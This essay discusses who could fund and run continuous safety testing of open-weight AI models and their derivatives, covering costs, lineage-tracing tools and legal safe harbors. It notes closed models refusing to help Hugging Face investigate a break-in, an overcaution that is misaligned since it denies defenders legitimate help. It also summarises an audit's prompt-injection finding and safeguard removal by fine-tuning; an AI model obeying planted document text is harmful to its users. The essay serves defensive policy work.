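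Of the ways open-source security has been funded, pooled funds are the most promising for testing open-weight models, but their backers could have a conflict of interest. The companies that paid for OpenSSL's audit ran OpenSSL on their own servers and wanted an accurate assessment of it. Several of the companies that now support Alpha-Omega sell closed models, release open-weight ones, or do both. If they paid for public tests of models, they would be paying to have their own and their competitors' products judged, and would need to give up control over which models the testers chose and what they published.

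The safetensors format for AI models is already a counterpart to work on registries. It protects everyone who uses it from hidden code but cannot change how a model behaves.

### Where the comparison breaks down

OpenSSL's developers repaired Heartbleed quickly, and most server operators could install the new version without changing anything else. But Schneier pointed out within days that many cheap devices contained OpenSSL and could not be updated. Fixing copies already in use is therefore a problem for software as well as for open-weight models, though replacing a model usually takes more work. A new version may answer ordinary questions differently, so a company has to repeat its tests before switching, and anyone who fine-tuned the old version has to repeat that work on the new one.

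Users' motives differ more sharply between open-source software and open-weight models. Someone running a server vulnerable to Heartbleed was a potential victim and wanted it fixed, whereas someone who uses a model to write malware prefers the version without working safeguards and will keep it. A fund can pay to find the weakness in those safeguards, and even to correct it in the next release, without affecting the people exploiting it.

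Software auditors also agree more about what counts as a flaw than people who test AI models do. Heartbleed let strangers read a server's memory, which everyone would call a flaw. Whether a model should explain how old malware works depends on who is asking, and a developer can answer a bad test result by saying the model behaved as intended. OpenSSF had trouble describing its 52 issues, which shows that software has doubtful cases too, but an engineer can usually settle them by showing what an attacker could do.

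OpenSSL, Log4j and XZ Utils were all short of paid staff, but the developers of the leading open-weight models include some of the richest companies in the world. A grant to help Google test Gemma would mostly save Google money. The people in a position more like that of Lasse Collin, the XZ Utils maintainer, are the volunteers who convert models into other formats and maintain the tools for running them, and the outsiders who test the models. One drawback of paying outside testers is that, unlike OpenSSL's developers, they can publish a fault but must leave the repair to the model's developer.

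### What these funds pay for in AI

In late 2024, Alpha-Omega paid the security firm Ada Logics, through OSTIF, to audit 25 popular AI software projects, including Hugging Face's Transformers library and Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers. The auditors, Korczynski and Korczynski, found that 16 of the projects had no policy for reporting security flaws and 20 relied on other software with known vulnerabilities. Automated testing that they added to one project has since found nearly 50 bugs, at least 10 of them relevant to security.

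They also reviewed each project manually for four hours, about 100 hours in all, and found 10 flaws specific to AI. One application had an ordinary programming error, with an ordinary fix, that let an attacker type the markers that separate messages and so pass off a message as an instruction from the application itself.

Another of the 10 was more like a fault in a model. The application let people ask questions about their own documents. By planting text in one document, the auditors got the model to give harmful health advice and ignore other documents. They could not point to any line of code that caused this, and they knew of no existing mechanism that would prevent it. This is the closest that Alpha-Omega's published work comes to behavioral testing, but the audit examined an application and did not compare the models that people might run inside it. A later Alpha-Omega audit covered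 vLLM, another program for running models.

OpenSSF's AI group concentrates on supply chains. It has published a standard for signing models, which lets users check that a file is the one the developer released. Nvidia already uses the standard to sign models in its own catalog. For 2026, the group wanted model hubs to support signing by default and leading laboratories to sign their open models. Signatures that also recorded a model's parent would help testers trace derivatives, but would not show how a derivative behaves.

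The Sovereign Tech Agency would be an awkward place to apply for money to test models. On its *Applications Open* page, the agency asks for work on "open digital base technologies" that costs more than €50,000. It mainly funds development, and applicants can include a security audit only if the rest of the work requires it. In its *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey*, which closed on November 30, 2026, the agency asked about components that other software builds on. An open-weight model or a shared set of tests might fit that description if the people designing the European fund interpret it that way.

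## Which institutions could be paid to monitor open models continuously?

A small permanent team could test the most-used new open-weight models and derivatives for roughly $2 million to $5 million a year. Several kinds of institution could afford that, but it is harder to find one that is both free to publish unfavorable results and able to act on them. University researchers have little to lose by criticizing a model but cannot remove a dangerous one. Model hubs can, but they profit from hosting models.

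### The job, step by step

Whoever did the work would repeat six steps:

1. Detect new uploads on the main hubs.
2. Infer each model's parent if the uploader has not named it.
3. Choose which models to test.
4. Run a fixed set of tests and save the answers.
5. Publish the results, with the exact version of the model and of the tests.
6. Alert the people who can act on a serious fault.

Software can detect new and changed repositories because hubs list them, but it has to cover more than Hugging Face. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examined 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend models without safeguards. Of these, 43% mentioned Ollama's registry and only 14% direct downloads from Hugging Face.

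No plausible budget covers every upload, so choosing what to test matters most. Download counts are a good first criterion. *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (baeke.info, 2026), which summarizes Hugging Face's own figures, reports that 1.5% of the roughly 2.96 million public models account for 99.2% of downloads. That is about 44,400 models. A team testing 100 a day could finish in about 15 months, and many of the models would not need this kind of safety test because they do not generate text.

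A list of popular models would miss new releases, which have few downloads, and little-used models built for crime. The team could therefore reserve some tests for models whose uploaders say they have removed the safeguards. In early 2026, 10a Labs counted 879 to 1,077 uploads of such models a month. The census found 3,471 original models and 8,164 compressed copies of them, and three accounts had made just over half of the copies. Compression sometimes changes a model's behavior, so the team could test each original fully and still give most copies a shorter test.

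The team could run another ten tests a day on models picked at random. After a year it would have tested 3,650, enough to estimate how common a fault is across the hub to within about 1.6 percentage points. Without a random sample, nobody could tell whether the untested models were better or worse than the tested ones.

The last step depends on knowing which models are related. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face count of 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, growing by 180 to 210 a day. Testers who found a serious fault in a Qwen model could not write to every uploader, but a hub with reliable records of which models derive from which could put a warning on all the affected pages.

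### Working out where a model came from

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face have a listed parent model. For the rest, researchers can try to work out a model's ancestry from the model itself, a method called model heritage inference.

A derivative model can be traced to its parent because fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so the two models' weights still resemble each other. One measure of resemblance is the cosine between two models' lists of weights, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.998 between a heavily compressed copy of Mistral-7B and the original, and 0.003 between the copy and an unrelated model of the same shape.

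One such comparison takes little compute, but mapping a whole hub would require millions of them. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reconstructed a family graph of just over 500 models, about as many as Hugging Face receives in an hour by Cisco's estimate.

Casper and colleagues list other difficulties:

- A merged model has several parents, and most methods look for one.
- Even if a method finds all the parents, it may not show how much each contributed.
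- Distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another's answers, can pass on behavior without passing on weights.
- Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can alter the weights to disguise it.
- Any method will produce some false matches and miss some real ones.

modelDNA, which its two independent developers released in July 2026, reduces the first two problems and the problem of scale. It reads a sample of the weights, always from the same positions, so it needs 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of about 15 gigabytes. That takes about two minutes on an ordinary computer. Even if all of the roughly 12,300 models uploaded each day were suitable, 18 computers could keep up.

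modelDNA also needs far fewer comparisons than a brute-force search, because it checks each upload against only 37 well-known foundation models. One day's uploads take about 455,000 comparisons, whereas searching for their parents among all 2.96 million models would take 36 billion. The tool may identify the foundation model but not the steps in between, so if someone introduced a fault in an intermediate fine-tune, the team would still have to find that model's descendants another way.

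For merges, Bin Adil and Aamir use the fact that most merging methods roughly average the parents' weights. Let y be the sampled weights of the merged model and x₁, x₂ and so on those of its parents. Then

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, where the shares α add up to 1.

The parents are usually fine-tunes of the same base model, x₀, and so are nearly identical, which makes it hard to tell their shares apart. Subtracting the base leaves only what each fine-tune changed:

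y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + α₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

These changes tend to point in different directions, so a standard least-squares fit can separate them. For one merge whose creator had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the fit gave 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But the user has to supply a list of possible parents, and the calculated shares can be misleading if a true parent is missing from it.

The tool's accuracy is promising but uncertain. It found the right parent for all 13 derivatives in its main test and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with wrong parents. With so few comparisons, the true rate of false matches could be as high as 3.4% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Even a rate of one in 1,000 would mean that about 3.6% of unrelated models matched at least one of the 37 foundation models by mistake, assuming the errors were independent.

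Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst mistake their tool could make. The tool gives no firm verdict when the evidence is middling, and otherwise reports only that the weights are "statistically consistent" with a particular parent model. It cannot detect distillation, and a skilled person could still disguise a model. Unless a monitoring team paid for the tool's upkeep or replaced it, the team would be relying on two volunteers, much as Linux relied on the maintainer of XZ Utils.

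A family tree could also help the team decide what to test. Of 17,500 relatives of Mistral-7B, only 300 had scores on a test of truthfulness. Horwitz and colleagues estimated the other scores from each model's nearest relatives and report that this worked surprisingly well. Estimating is riskier for safeguards, because a person can remove them in an afternoon without changing the model's place in the tree. The team could use estimates to find models that probably share a fault, but would then have to confirm it with direct tests.

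### What it would cost

Suppose that the team tests 100 small models a day, using two processor-hours each, and five large ones, using 32 processor-hours each. That makes 360 processor-hours a day. At $2.50 an hour, the annual cost is

360 × $2.50 × 365 = $328,500.

Eight staff at $200,000 each would cost $1.6 million, for a total of about $1.93 million. Wages would make up 83% of it.

Two of these assumptions can be replaced with real figures. Customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 processor in October 2026. The budget of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a new American nonprofit, is a rough guide to staff costs. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reports that AVERI wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations. That is about $464,000 per staff member per year, including the institute's other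 expenses.

The first budget also leaves out the cost of people to check the automated grading, which is often unreliable. If each test produces 1,000 answers and people check ten of them, they would rate about 383,000 answers a year. Souly and colleagues paid about $1.84 per rating.

| Annual cost | First assumptions | Sourced figures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 small models a day | $182,500 | $200,000 |
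| 5 large models a day | $146,000 | $160,000 |
| Eight staff | $1,600,000 | $3,714,000 |
| Human checks of 10 answers per model | – | $705,000 |
| Total | $1,928,500 | $4,779,000 |

The higher total probably overestimates the cost of this job, because AVERI's budget covers office costs and policy work as well as salaries. Even that total comes to about $125 per model tested. A check at that price makes sense for a derivative with a few dozen users, whereas the $50,000 audit in the earlier example was worth buying only if many companies used the same model.

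The weakest assumption is that each large model needs only 32 processor-hours. That is one hour on the 32 processors a tester would probably rent to run a trillion-parameter model uncompressed, which is barely enough to ask 700 questions at a slow speed and leaves no time for setup. If each of the five large models a day took ten hours, computing would cost about $1.8 million a year instead of $360,000. At $200,000 per person, wages would then be less than half of the total. The team could avoid most of the extra cost by testing compressed versions, or by budgeting for fewer large models, since five rarely appear in one day.

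The budget covers only prompting models as uploaded. Testing how well their safeguards survive fine-tuning would cost extra. Twenty low-rank fine-tuning attempts on a trillion-parameter model would take about $14,800 in processor time, or $178,000 a year for one new flagship model a month. That is affordable, and it would fill a gap in what most developers report.

### What Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend

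In November 2026, the developer Z.ai and Concordia AI, the social enterprise that already publishes quarterly risk assessments, published a joint framework for managing the risks of open-weight models. In it, Tse and colleagues recommend technical monitoring of publicly hosted derivatives, along with shared systems for early warnings and incident response. They also suggest studying how people misuse similar models that companies host, where misuse is easier to see.

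They concede that monitoring after release remains "methodologically underdeveloped" and that these measures would not restore the developer's ability to see what users do. Developers can build signals into a model so that others can trace it, but these signals are hard to preserve once anyone can alter the weights. Casper and colleagues likewise report that common changes such as fine-tuning, merging and compression can make current watermarks undetectable.

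Z.ai's name on this recommendation matters because derivatives of its own GLM-5.3 with the safeguards removed are on Hugging Face. Z.ai had already released that model more cautiously, first letting selected security partners test it, then offering it as a service, and publishing the weights last. But the framework's passage on monitoring derivatives is brief and includes no budget or named operator.

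The framework also bases the amount of scrutiny on how a model compares with the best closed models. Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive measures, including continuous monitoring after release, for open-weight models that exceed the closed frontier. Models at the frontier would get standardized evaluations, and those well below it would get simpler checks and industry self-governance. Since the best open-weight models still trail the closed ones by months, a strict reading of this rule would exempt all open-weight models from continuous monitoring.

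That makes sense if the aim is to catch abilities that are new to the world. It makes less sense for faults that harm a model's own users, or for abilities that closed models have but refuse to use for attacks. A model with its safeguards removed may be the most capable one a criminal can get, even if it is several months behind the frontier. How widely people use a model and which requests its derivatives will fulfill are better guides for monitoring than its rank.

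### Five candidates

| Candidate | Independence | Lasting income | Technical access | Legal protection for testers | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Good toward developers, weaker toward ministers | Public budgets, which can change with the government | Public weights, sometimes early access | Could be strong, if lawmakers provide it | Varies; strongest at the EU AI Office |
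| Hubs | Weak | Good while the business does well | Best, because they see every upload | Could require it in their terms | Can label or remove models on their own sites |
| Industry-funded consortium | Weak unless sponsors give up control | Fair, if members commit for several years | Good for members' models | Members could promise it for their own models | Mostly persuasion |
| Philanthropic or university observatory | Good | Poor, unless a donor makes a long grant | Public files and data | Weak | Publicity |
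| Independent auditors | Depends on who hires them | Good if customers or the law require audits | Good where a client cooperates | By contract with clients | Can withhold approval |

Government institutes already have skilled testers and could pay the full cost of continuous monitoring from a small part of a national budget. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that AI safety and security institutes lead the work on risk thresholds and test methods. It also asks for a system to monitor AI incidents and for countries to share information about threats. The think tank says European money goes mostly to computers and training models, with comparatively little for protection against misuse, and suggests paying for more protection through national programs and Horizon Europe, the EU's research program.

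An earlier report from the same think tank shows why one government may be an unreliable sponsor. Özcan and colleagues proposed that the EU AI Office's network of evaluators develop methods for open-weight models as well as enforce the AI Act. But they found that Britain's institute focused on leading models and Singapore's more on particular applications, while the American institute's future was uncertain. The American and British institutes have since tested open-weight flagships, mainly to answer questions about national security and competition. They would need a wider mandate from their governments to check thousands of derivatives that matter mostly to the people using them.

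Hubs are best placed to do this monitoring. They see each upload first, can require uploaders to name the parent model, and could run a short test before a model becomes public. Tse and colleagues argue that once a developer no longer controls access, hosting platforms and the companies that deploy models have the main remaining means of control. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users in 2025, so even the larger budget would cost about 37 cents per user per year. That budget is also about 3% of the revenue implied by the price Nvidia has agreed to pay for Hugging Face.

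But a hub that published bad results would be criticizing its suppliers, and Hugging Face would also be criticizing its owner's competitors once Nvidia owns it. A hub also can't remove files from other sites. One of the three accounts that made most of the compressed copies in 10a Labs' census has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says copies of the account's files are still in circulation.

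An industry consortium could pay for continuous monitoring as easily as technology companies pay for open-source security. Members that host models can see when customers start using a new technique for fraud or hacking, and could warn the others. A consortium is therefore well suited to running the early-warning system that Concordia AI and Z.ai want, but less suited to publishing tests, because its sponsors have a conflict of interest.

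Universities and independent researchers have already built much of what an observatory would need. Horwitz and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem propose that researchers jointly chart all public models in a "Model Atlas", and have mapped about 63,000 as an illustration. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. It attributes 21% of downloads to fine-tunes, 16% to models with further general training and 4% to quantized versions, which suggests that derivatives make up a large share of downloads.

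These projects lack regular updates and behavioral tests. *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes its dataset as lasting scientific infrastructure, but its download data end in August 2025. 10a Labs published its census in September 2026, about six months after the last uploads it counted. Lambert and Brand identify derivatives by the parent model the uploader names, so they miss models like Cursor's Composer 2. The modelDNA developers do update their public family tree every week, but the tree includes only 55 models.

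A donor could combine such projects and pay people to run tests. Epoch AI's proposed renewal from Coefficient Giving averages almost $23 million a year, more than four times the larger budget here. The main weakness is that a donor can lose interest. A five-year grant with renewal decided in the fourth year would at least give users warning before the results stopped.

Independent auditors seem an obvious candidate, though AVERI does not plan to carry out audits itself. *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a think tank that wants to make outside audits of leading developers effective and universal. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, who wrote that piece, told Kahn that accounting and testing firms or new companies could do the audits. By January 2026 AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted. Its funders include Coefficient Giving, current and former non-executive employees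 of leading AI companies, and the AI Underwriting Company, which has an interest in checking whether customers meet its insurance standards.

AVERI also wants auditors to examine the organizations that build AI instead of individual models (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026, *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors*). That could work well for Alibaba or Google, where an audit can show whether staff test models properly and tell the truth about the results. But many derivatives come from individuals who have no safety department to inspect and would not hire an auditor. An audit firm could still monitor open models continuously if a government or foundation hired it.

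None of the five candidates combines strong independence with the power to act, so it would be better to divide the job. A nonprofit or university group could choose the models, run the tests and publish the results itself, so that hubs could not quietly suppress a finding. A government or several donors could pay for the work under a contract of at least five years. Hubs could supply upload data and download counts, display the results and decide which models to remove, so the testers would not need that power. Hubs would also publicly explain any decision to leave a dangerous model online.

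### Permission to test

A monitoring team would ask models for illegal or dangerous help thousands of times a day, and would sometimes remove their safeguards. A license may forbid both, even for someone trying to make the model safer, so researchers ask for a legal safe harbor, which is a developer's promise not to sue or cut off people who test in good faith and report their findings responsibly.

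According to Casper and colleagues, many open-weight developers encourage research and some take part in programs that pay people to report flaws, but some major developers do not consistently offer researchers a safe harbor. Changes in licensing may be making this problem more common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* shows that models anyone may use freely make up a falling share of downloads, mainly because licenses with acceptable-use policies have replaced older ones.

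A professor with a university legal department might accept the risk for one model, but a team testing 38,000 models a year could not negotiate with every uploader. The team could sensibly start by asking the developers of the most common parent models, such as Alibaba, Meta and Google, to extend the promise to derivatives. Hubs could also make permission for good-faith testing a condition of uploading a model. The team would need both the developers' promise and the hubs' condition, because the condition would not override a parent model's license if its developer had never agreed to it.

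A developer's promise cannot excuse a tester from criminal law, which matters when a test might produce illegal images or working malware. Nor can it stop an uploader from suing over a report that wrongly calls a model stolen or unsafe. Bin Adil and Aamir were thinking of defamation when they decided that a false match would disqualify a new version of their tool. Lawmakers could protect registered testers who follow published rules, and a government that pays for monitoring would have good reason to ask for that protection.

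### Is the monitoring worth doing?

One objection is that most derivatives add very little danger. About 86% of Hugging Face's models have been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total, according to baeke.info. 10a Labs found that 41% of the repositories linked to safeguard removal hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are much less capable than the leading models. Tse and colleagues consider a model's added risk minimal if it only offers abilities that people can already get cheaply elsewhere.

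This is a good reason to ignore most uploads, as the budget above does, but a weaker reason to ignore all of them. Tse and colleagues also point out that a skilled team can remove a powerful model's safeguards once and publish the result, so ordinary users don't need the skill to do it themselves. A few derivatives of the best models could therefore matter more than thousands of small ones. 10a Labs classified a quarter of the applications it found as explicitly malicious, though it used an AI model to sort them and did not check that model's accuracy against human judgments. Most monitoring would also serve people with ordinary aims, who want to know whether a popular fine-tune has lost safeguards by accident.

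Others may object that the most dangerous copies will be private. A government or criminal group can download a model, alter it and never publish the result. 10a Labs' census missed private repositories and files that people host themselves, as well as two Chinese sites, ModelScope and Gitee. Monitors of public models could not see private copies, so a report that found nothing alarming would not prove that no dangerous copies existed.

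Public copies are still worth watching because they show what someone can get without expertise. The tampering tests are more useful for private copies. If testers can strip the safeguards from a new flagship model in a day for a few hundred dollars, defenders should assume that others have done so, whether or not a copy appears on a hub. Adding ModelScope would be simpler and would mostly require Chinese-speaking staff and the site's cooperation.

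Publishing the results could also help criminals, because a table showing which models agree to the most harmful requests would help them choose one. It might even reward uploaders who advertise low refusal rates by confirming their claims. Many stripped models already carry searchable tags, so hiding their names would achieve little. But the results would give criminals new information if they showed that an untagged model was good at hacking or that one stripped version worked much better than the rest.

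The team could publish full results for models meant for ordinary use and only totals for models stripped of their safeguards. It could first send the names and scores of the most dangerous models to hubs and government institutes. If a hub did nothing within a set period, the team could announce that it had reported a model to the hub, without naming the model. This would put less pressure on the hub than naming it. Withholding results would also make them harder for others to check, so the team should let a few trusted outsiders repeat the tests.

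Monitoring could also burden people who have done nothing wrong. Security researchers need models that answer questions about attacks, as Hugging Face found when closed models refused to help it investigate a break-in at the company. 10a Labs classed three-quarters of the applications as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. If hubs deleted every model with a high compliance score, they would take useful tools away from defenders and novelists. Tse and colleagues mention identity checks and usage monitoring by platforms, which would affect far more people than testing the models would.

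The six steps can be done without tracking users. A monitor needs the public files and total download counts, but no names or prompts. The burden comes mainly from how hubs use the results, so they should treat a high compliance score as a reason to examine what a model can do and how its uploader describes it. Uploaders also need a quick way to challenge a false match or a grading mistake, and someone on the eight-person team should be responsible for answering them.
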